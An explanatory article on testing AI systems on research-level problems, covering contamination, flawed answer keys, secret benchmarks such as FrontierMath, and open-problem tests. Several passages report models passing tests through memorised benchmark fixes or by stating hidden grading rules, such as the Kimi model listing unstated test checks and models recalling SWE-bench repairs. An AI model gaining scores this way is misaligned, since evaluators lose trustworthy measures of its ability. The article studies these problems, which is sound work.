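# Known answers versus new problems in testing AI on hard tasks

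## Why is it hard to test AI on problems that are both new and checkable?

Researchers find out what an AI system can do by giving it problems and grading its answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that many systems attempt under the same rules. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) recounts that the early benchmarks for language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large bodies of writing) drew on standardised exams, often with multiple-choice questions. Evaluators have since moved to harder problems, including questions that working mathematicians and physicists face, for which correct answers are hard to obtain.

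An answer key records the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer to a test problem, established independently of the system under test. For a sum, that is a number. For a theorem, the grader needs a *reference solution*, a worked solution that people have checked, to compare answers against. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that reference solutions also prove that the task is possible. It adds that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task rather than an incapable model.

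Testers usually run a model inside a *harness*, the code around it that gives it tools, limits and instructions. The score depends on both the model and the harness, because the harness determines how long the model may work and whether it may run programs or search the web. Some harnesses combine several models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes systems in which one chatbot answers and another checks the answer, often over several rounds.

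Web access matters because of *contamination*, which means that the model has access to all or much of a test problem's solution through training data or live search. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered its training data. The model cannot have memorized a solution that appeared later, but it can still look it up if it has a search tool. Abram argues that an evaluator has to control both training data and search. He adds that a paper's contents also spread through Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks, so blocking the paper may not block the result.

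An *open problem* is a well-posed problem that nobody has completely solved. Its solution cannot leak into training data until someone finds it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved conjectures about integer sequences, describes this as a secondary advantage of open problems.

The question is pressing in 2026 because models now solve some open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures in the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. Meanwhile, models soon solve nearly all the problems in tests with known answers. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a privately held collection of mathematics problems.

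### What an evaluator wants, and why the wishes conflict

In an ideal test problem, someone reliable knows the answer, the model cannot have seen that answer before, and grading takes little effort. Each of these is easy to get on its own. A textbook exercise has a reliable answer and takes almost no effort to grade, and the model cannot have already seen the answer to a famous unsolved conjecture.

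The process that makes people confident in a hard answer also makes that answer available to AI models. Mathematicians become sure of a proof largely by publishing it. Referees read it, other specialists try to build on it, and mistakes come to light over months or years. But publication also puts the proof on the web, where a search tool can find it immediately and the next model's developers will probably collect it for training.

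Secrecy avoids this, but it means fewer people check the solutions. For First Proof, a test built from research problems that their solvers had not yet published, a single outside expert refereed each human solution, and the reports led to revisions in some of them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). That is a reasonable precaution, though much less scrutiny than a well-used theorem gets. An answer key can be wrong even when the solutions are already public. In *OpenFrontiers*, a collection of research problems with a benchmark attached, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) removed one problem from an early list of solved ones because the claimed solution turned out to have been refuted.

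A program can instantly grade a numerical answer by comparing it with a key, but research results mostly come as proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common, so someone still has to read each submission even when there is a reference solution. Anthropic's guide describes grading by code as fast and cheap but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form, and grading by human experts as the gold standard but expensive and slow. In the second batch of First Proof, it took 30 referees to grade 39 submitted solutions. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that Abouzaid counted among the main findings "how hard it is to check these solutions". Adamczewski and Bloom observe that the grading has to be repeated for every new system.

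Abram describes a choice between known problems, where retrieval contaminates the test, and unknown ones, where nobody can verify the result. If you ask a system with web access to prove the no-cloning theorem (a standard result in quantum physics that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied), you will mostly learn how well it retrieves and summarises. If you ask it a question that no physicist has answered, you may have nothing to check its answer against.

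This slightly overstates the dilemma. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of test problems from scientific and practical work, doesn't require anyone to know a correct solution in advance, provided that people can objectively recognise one when it appears. Abram similarly sees a way forward in problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify. The value of a test on open problems then depends on how well correct solutions can be recognised, and for most of research mathematics, doing this well is either laborious or limited to certain forms of answer.

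### One lemma at four stages

A lemma is a smaller theorem that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. As an invented example, suppose a mathematician named Vera needs a lemma about networks, which are points joined by links, for a paper she is writing. Her lemma is that every network of a certain kind can be cut into two equal halves by removing at most a tenth of its links. She does not yet know how to prove it.

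At this point the lemma is open. If a model produces a correct proof, it cannot have copied one, so success is strong evidence that it can solve new problems. The evaluator learns very little from a failure, because the lemma could be false, or true but too hard for anyone to prove. The evaluator also can't run the usual check for a broken task, because there is no reference solution to show that the task is possible.

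How hard an answer is to grade depends on whether the lemma is true. If it is false, one small network may be enough to refute it. There are 92,378 ways to halve a network of twenty points, and a program can try them all and count the links each one cuts. If the lemma is true, the proof has to cover infinitely many networks, so checking them one by one can't prove it. Someone has to follow the argument, or a model has to write it in a form that a machine can check.

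A problem labeled "open" may also have been solved already, since the label means only that a search of the literature has not found a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Yao and colleagues are cautious about the label. They mark 46% of the 12,151 problems in their collection as "unassessed", mostly because the source lists make no claim about the problems' current status.

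Suppose a mathematician, Vera, proves a lemma after three weeks of work. A colleague checks the proof and agrees with it, and the file stays on her laptop. This is the best time to use the lemma to test an AI. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal test built from such questions, which arose in a mathematician's own research and which the mathematician has solved but not yet posted online. If an AI fails to prove Vera's lemma, the failure is informative because the lemma is true and a person proved it in three weeks. As long as her proof stays secret, the AI also cannot succeed by copying it.

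Even when a problem seems new, its answer can rely heavily on a closely related proof that already exists. While preparing the second batch of problems, Abouzaid and colleagues dropped one candidate because a model's answer immediately reduced it to a result in the literature, and another because a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly. The mathematicians who proposed those problems had presumably thought them newer than they were. Suitable problems are also scarce. *First Proof* estimates that a typical mathematician might pose and answer only a few a year, and will want to publish them.

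Vera posts her paper in March, so a model with a January training cutoff has not learned the proof, but it can find it if the harness allows web access. The same question therefore tests two different abilities depending on that setting. Yao and colleagues measured the difference by giving seven AI agents 40 recently solved research problems and accepting only proofs that a machine could check. With no outside material to consult, the agents solved between 0 and 7 of the problems. With access to the live web they solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. Looking up an existing proof is the right thing for a research assistant to do, and Abram counts it as a feature, but it is little evidence of how the system would do on a problem with no published solution.

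If Vera had help from an AI system, the problem may not be new to later versions of that system. Yao and colleagues collected 110 problems solved in 2026, and the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics in 55 of them. Yao and colleagues argue that a model descended from the one that produced a solution has in effect seen it, whatever its official training cutoff, so they leave such problems out when they score that model.

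By the following year, Vera's paper is in the training data of a new model, and turning off web access no longer helps. A correct proof may now come from recall, reasoning or a mixture of the two, and the score does not distinguish between them. A failure is still informative, because a model that cannot reconstruct a proof from its training data is probably weak in that area. Tests of AI on software tasks have the same problem. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair code, describes benchmarks built from public repositories, where anyone can see both the fault and its fix, and concludes that contamination through training inevitably grows as a benchmark ages.

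The lemma's stage therefore also depends on the model being tested. In the same week, Vera's question can be a fair test for the January model (with the web off) and a memory test for its successor. For benchmarks of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on those that remain. This should work for a while, but the easier problems will probably drop out first, so the remaining set gets harder as it shrinks.

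### The kinds of problem on offer

Test designers have dealt with this conflict by choosing different kinds of problem, which the table compares. In the table, a *verifier* is a conventional computer program that checks a proposed solution by calculation, as with the twenty-point network. A *formal statement* expresses the problem in a language such as Lean, so that a small trusted program can check every step of a proof. A *validator* is a language model, or several working together, that judges an answer when no ground truth exists.

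| Type of problem | Who knows the answer? | Could the model have met it? | How does grading work? | Can evaluators use it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published and solved | Anyone who reads the literature | Yes, in training or by search | A program or a person compares the answer with the known one | Yes, but newer models are likelier to have learned it |
| Newly written and secret | The author and the evaluator | Only through a leak | Usually a program compares a final answer with the key | Yes, while the secret holds |
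| Solved but unpublished | The solver and a few others | Not the solution itself, barring a leak; perhaps a close relative | Experts read each proof | No, once the problem and solution are public |
| Open, with a verifier | Nobody | No complete solution exists to be met | A program tests the proposed object | Until someone solves it; after that, only with models trained earlier |
| Open, with a formal statement | Nobody | No complete solution exists to be met | A proof checker tests every step | Until someone solves it; after that, only with models trained earlier |
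| Open, graded by judgement | Nobody, as far as a search can tell | Only if the search missed an existing answer | Validators screen the answers and people decide | Until people accept an answer |

Secret problems come closest to having all three properties. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents a benchmark of unpublished physics problems with answers, such as arrays of decimal numbers, that a program can compare and a model can hardly guess. One worked example is public, but the solutions to the other 70 challenges are private. The US standards agency also announced a programme in July 2026 with test data that model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder, however. Abram criticises the physics benchmark because its problems are costly to produce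 and reflect individual researchers' biases, and because its evaluation procedure is opaque.

The method of grading limits which open problems a test can include. HorizonMath, the benchmark from *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), includes only problems where a program can check a proposed answer, which excludes most statements of the form "every network can be cut in half like this". *Formal Conjectures* (2026) can include such statements because it collects problems written in Lean, many of them open. A machine-checked proof then settles the formal statement beyond reasonable doubt, but not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) insist in *From Solvers to Research* that this match needs its own review.

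Relying on judgement to check answers covers the widest range of problems but is the least reliable method. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They used validators to filter out false answers before people reviewed the rest, but they acknowledge that the validators are often wrong. *HorizonMath* argues that ambiguous questions, brittle checking and the need for volunteers limit UQ's ability to measure progress on unsolved problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, tries to make judgement more reliable by favouring problems where an expert can inspect a decisive step of the proof or repeat a calculation on which the answer depends.

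## What is a score on already solved problems worth?

Published problems with known answers are the cheapest test material. Someone has already verified the answer, and the historical record, such as how long a conjecture stood before anyone proved it, gives a rough idea of how hard people found the problem. New questions cost far more. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions by subject experts, at over $120,000.

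A reference solution also makes it easier to give partial credit for an incomplete proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared the marks out of 7 that experts and language models gave to the same proofs. OpenAI's o3 differed from the experts' marks by 1.76 points on average without supporting material, and by 0.49 with a reference solution and a marking scheme. These proofs came from two weak models and about 70% of them deserved zero, which makes grading easier than usual. The experts complained that marking schemes written by a model gave points for steps in the official solution and didn't account for other approaches.

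All of this depends on publication, which also exposes the answer to models.

### How can the answer reach the model?

In the simplest case, the training text contains the problem with its full solution. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for this in base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with their answers. In one case it reproduced a typo from the original. It reproduced both the question and the reference answer exactly for 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9.1% and 0.8%.

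A model can also pick up hints from discussions, release notes or grading rules. The same researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions for a task on harmonising music in the style of Bach. It listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task never mentions them. This could have been a good guess, because vocal ranges are fairly conventional. But an automatic judge found that the model stated hidden rules while it worked on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, which is harder to explain as guessing.

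Closely related results, like those that led First Proof to drop two candidate problems, are probably the hardest route to block, because searching the training data for the text of the problem would not find them.

Finally, an agent with web access can find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on six sets of medical questions, many of which have been copied onto exam-preparation sites and forums. It distinguishes between search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source passage, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. The main agent tested, Tongyi DeepResearch, found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. Its current answer was right 19% of the time before it found the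 leaked one and 79% of the time on the next turn. The first figure is low partly because a turn with no answer counted as wrong. Pages that contained the question without the answer did not consistently help.

### How much does contamination raise a score?

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately train models on test questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. They fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the text without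 learning any mathematics from it.

Memorized solutions were also fragile. When the researchers made the models choose their words more randomly, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, with the largest drops on long solutions. This suggests that models will rarely reproduce a long research proof word for word after seeing it a few times. I'm wary of relying on this, however, because the largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than current systems, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

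Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used 74 larger models, all versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had trained further under known conditions. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, and subtracted the same gap for a clean model. Training on the test questions produced an advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording, while training only on the legitimate practice questions produced none.

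The two researchers then applied the method to 47 public models and found that paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking, with no model moving more than three places. In their simulations, contamination had to favour some models by about 16 points before the order changed much. But these models were of the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and contamination may have become more uneven across models since then. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that ERNIE recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while the other three models recited none of it. A stable ranking is also little help in judging whether any of the models can do hard mathematics, because that depends on the absolute score.

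Leaks during search are harder to measure, since searching also helps an agent legitimately. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Leaked answers alone probably can't explain that much, because their detector found an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

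### Working back from the score to the ability

A simple formula shows why the same amount of leakage can matter so much in one test and so little in another. Suppose a share *c* of the test items is contaminated. The model gets a fraction *r* of those items right and a fraction *p* of the unseen items right. Its observed score *S* is

S = c·r + (1 − c)·p

and solving for the ability on unseen items gives

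p = (S − c·r) / (1 − c).

If 30% of the items are contaminated, the model gets 90% of those right, and its overall score is 55%, then its accuracy on the remaining items is p = (0.55 − 0.27) / 0.70 = 0.40. The reported score is 15 percentage points too high as a measure of the model's accuracy on unseen problems.

Evaluators rarely know *c*, however, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The table keeps the score at 0.55 and *r* at 0.9.

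| Contaminated share *c* | Estimated ability on unseen items *p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 |

The contaminated share can't be above about 0.61 here, because at that point the contaminated items account for the whole score. So an evaluator who knows nothing about *c* can only say that the model's ability on unseen items is between 0 and 0.55. Uncertainty about *r* also affects the estimate. With *c* at 0.3, the estimate is 0.49 if the model gets 70% of the contaminated items right, and 0.36 if it gets all of them right.

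Contamination inflates a score S by S − p = c·(r − p), where p is the model's accuracy on unseen problems, c is the share of contaminated items, and r is its accuracy on those items. The inflation is therefore largest on problems the model would otherwise fail. Gemini could already answer nearly all the MedQA questions, so contamination could add little to its score. The effect is much larger on very hard problems. A model that can solve only 5% of unseen problems would score about 31% if 30% of the items were contaminated and it got 90% of those right.

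*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides real data for the formula. The paper recalculates each score with every recited problem marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's score on GSM8K from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% is a lower bound on ERNIE's score without contamination, since it assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of the recited problems by itself. The same figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the recited problems right and about 86% of the others. If the others were unseen, contamination added only about 5 points. But ERNIE may have trained on those as well without reciting them exactly, in which case 86% is too high an estimate of its score on unseen problems.

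The formula also assumes that contaminated and unseen items are equally difficult. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear in training data than hard ones written by specialists. If so, *p* measures ability on the harder part of the test, and a clean model of the same ability would score higher than *p* on the whole test. Checking a sample doesn't fully settle *c* either. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that the contaminated share of the sample may not match that of the whole benchmark.

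### Do scores fall after the training cutoff?

An evaluator can try to measure *p* directly by testing the model on problems that appeared after its training cutoff. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts an early example in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the programming site Codeforces had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) reports that every open model it tested did worse on forum problems from 2024 than on older ones.

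The evidence from harder mathematics is less clear. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* covers 145 problems from olympiads and the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 points out of 7 on problems from before its cutoff and 1.72 on later ones. o3 averaged 3.02 and 2.59, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.95 and 1.55.

Some of these differences come from the choice of problems. All 36 Putnam problems are from before Gemini's cutoff, and leaving them out shrinks its gap from 1.01 points to about 0.8. On two of the olympiads, o3 did better on the later problems, by 0.93 and 1.46 points, which contamination can't explain. With only five or six later problems from each olympiad, one unusually easy year can hide the effect of contamination or mimic it. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a test built from weekly word puzzles, found no significant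 difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024.

Even a large test that shows no gap may be contaminated. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. The eight models tested did about 2 points better, on average, on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of these papers, all three models they tried did worse on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The researchers also studied a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop after the cutoff. When they had a model reword the problem statements without changing the solutions, the clear drop disappeared.

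To see why, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers they knew it had trained on. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the rewritten ones. Rewriting seems to weaken the link to the memorized text, so finding no gap doesn't show that the model hadn't seen the source material.

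### What if the answer key is wrong?

Contamination makes a correct answer hard to interpret, and a faulty answer key does the same to a wrong answer. A widely used test of software repair turned out to have both problems.

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a fault reported in a public Python project. The model gets the report and the code, and hidden tests then check its repair. For a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of these tasks, which o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

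In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

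OpenAI found the 59.4% rate among tasks it picked because a strong model had trouble with them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the 500, though the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick may contain more. If passing those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Contamination can supply that inside knowledge, so a model that remembers a task could pass a flawed test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark,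 and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

This also limits what evaluators can learn from failures. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) acknowledges that its scores combine retrieval with reasoning because its problems predate the models' training cutoffs. It still treats the failures as evidence of real weakness, which is reasonable only if the tests accept every correct solution.

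### Can evaluators repair a published test?

The easiest remedy for contamination is to reword the problems or change their details. This completely removed the advantage that contamination gave the small models Schaeffer and colleagues trained, but it worked much less well when Sun and colleagues tested it on models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They took ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, trained them on the questions from five benchmarks, and tried 20 ways of altering those questions.

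Sun and colleagues judge each method by two measures. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the alteration. *Contamination resistance* is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals. Leaving a test unchanged gives perfect fidelity but can give poor resistance, while replacing a mathematics test with a history test could give good resistance but poor fidelity. None of the 20 methods gave significantly more resistance than leaving the questions unchanged across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. Perhaps larger models learn enough of a problem's substance to recall the answer from a paraphrase.

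Altering a question can also make it harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Without those models for comparison, the drop would have looked like severe contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that changes to 89 programming tasks lowered the score of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have memorized the original tasks, or the new versions may be harder.

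Similar scores on original and reworded problems do not prove that a test is uncontaminated. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on olympiad-style problems and reworded versions of them. Only o1-mini showed a noticeable gap, of 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. But this comparison fails if paraphrases have leaked into the training data too. When Xiao and Cheng applied it to models that had trained on paraphrased questions, it did not detect the contamination in any of them. Newly written questions of the same kind did.

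Tests for recall give much stronger evidence when they find it than when they don't. If a model writes out a long question and its answer without being shown either, it has almost certainly trained on them. But a test can miss recall when the text has changed. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more tests and rewritten reference solutions. The exact-match rule missed nearly all of these problems because the wording of the solutions had changed. OpenAI's interviews can catch looser forms of recall, but GPT-5 could see the reference repair and could give hints, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this.

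Evaluators can also remove the suspect items, but this may leave too few for a reliable score. Removing every problem that ERNIE recited from HumanEval would leave 6 of 164. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* restricts its main analysis to the 29 problems from 2025, a fifth of its collection. If those were marked only right or wrong, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Marking recited items wrong keeps the test at its full size, but it penalises a model for problems it might have solved anyway. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, this adjustment moves ERNIE from first to last among four models, which may be too large a drop.

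### Solved problems are a selected sample

Even with no contamination and a perfect answer key, a test of solved problems leaves out the problems that have defeated people. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of Hadamard matrices, square grids of +1s and −1s where any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size 4*k*, and have settled this for every *k* up to 166, but not for 167. A test drawn from the solved cases includes only sizes that human methods have reached. A high score on it could overstate how well a model would do on the open cases, which may need a new idea. The test could also understate the ability of a model whose strengths differ from those of mathematicians, such as one that can carry out much longer searches. Measuring a problem's difficulty by the years people spent on it has the same limitation, because those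 years show how hard it was for people.

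## Can problems with known answers be made new to the model?

Rewording a published problem often fails to hide it from a model that trained on the original. Test designers have therefore looked for problems that were not in the model's training data but whose answers people already know. They can write new problems and keep them private, or collect results published after the model's training ended. They can also train a separate model only on text from before some historical date, and ask it to work out discoveries made later.

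### Writing new problems and keeping them secret

The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems for testing AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, while the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI has published 12 problems as samples and keeps the rest private.

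The model answers by submitting a short Python program that returns a mathematical object, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It gets one point if the object matches the answer key and zero otherwise, so Epoch AI can test each new model without asking experts to read its work. The format also limits what problem writers can ask. A theorem stating that two kinds of object are always the same has no answer to compute, so a writer has to devise a calculation that needs the theorem.

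The form of a short answer matters because a guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question but almost no chance of hitting a twelve-digit number. The model may run programs as it works, but the rules limit trial and error by stopping each run after 30 seconds and capping the whole attempt at a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Abouzaid and colleagues point out that automatic grading also makes these problems suitable for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good outputs. A developer with many similar problems can use a program to assign the rewards. Models may therefore improve faster on questions with short answers than on mathematics in general, even if no test question leaks.

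Keeping the problems secret also requires deciding who may see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it was to get only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement, and Epoch AI has accepted that it should have told them more. In a discussion under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI referred to a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material, and a commenter advised getting that in writing.

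Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement, but the results are somewhat reassuring. When Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic had no access to the solutions under the published terms, so a model can evidently reach that level without them.

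Tier 4 stayed difficult for AI for little more than a year. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5% of the original 50 problems, or two or three of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that are still private. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

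The two scores come from different sets, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had correctly answered every Tier 4 problem that Epoch AI later corrected, and the old answer key had wrongly rejected those answers, the model would have solved at most about 15 of the 43 problems, or 35%.

### What the FrontierMath corrections imply

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the set, the figure rose to 42%. The share in the table counts both the problems Epoch AI corrected and those it removed.

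| Part of the test | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better, but a poor measure of how much mathematics the models could do. If a perfect mathematician could not have matched the old answer key on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, they would have scored only 62%.

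Experts wrote and vetted these problems, yet the errors lasted about a year and a half after Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. The most likely explanation is that few people had reason to work through the problems, since they were secret and no other work depended on their answers.

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had pointed out before. The problem's author agreed about the formula but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense was too strong.

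An answer key that AI models helped correct is slightly less independent of the models being tested than one that people wrote alone. If the reviewing models make the same mistake as the models being tested, they won't flag a wrong answer in the key that matches it. People who review only the flagged problems won't catch these errors either.

It has also become harder to make sure that people write new problems themselves. *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level questions by mathematicians, banned contributors who had submitted AI-generated questions and excluded their work. A question written by a model could be close to something in that model's training data, even if no person has seen the question before.

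### Collecting results from new papers

An evaluator can take problems from the research that mathematicians publish every week instead of commissioning them. In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) automated this using arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. One run began with 4,000 mathematics papers from May to September 2022. They obtained the source text of 3,922, which contained 14,747 theorems. A language model then picked out 407 theorems with a single exact answer and turned 401 of them into questions. A final filter removed questions that were easy to guess or that the paper's introduction answered, which left 280.

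The method kept fewer than 2% of the theorems, and those it kept are not typical of mathematics. It discards theorems that prove something exists without constructing it, and it discards inequalities because a weaker bound would also be true. More than 40% of the mathematics questions come from number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), where exact formulas are common.

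Converting a theorem into a question can also change its meaning. The paper illustrates the conversion with a theorem about permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. According to the theorem, there are *n*²/4 + 1 "shallow, 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations" when *n* is even. The question leaves out the word "shallow". For *n* = 4 the formula gives 5, but six orderings meet the other two conditions, which are that no three numbers increase from left to right and that the ordering stays the same if you reverse it and replace every number *k* with 5 − *k*. These are 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The extra one is 3412, which isn't shallow. A model that answered the question as worded would be marked wrong.

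During the test, a model receives the question along with everything in the paper before the theorem, so it could sometimes work out the intended question. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues also checked their mathematics questions by hand and removed the roughly 6% that did not meet their criteria.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 49.1% on the mathematics papers. It got 97.5% of the easy questions right and 27.9% of the hard ones, with difficulty based on how older models had done. These scores don't measure performance only on new problems, because the set combines papers from 2022, which any of these models could have trained on, with papers from December 2024 to March 2025.

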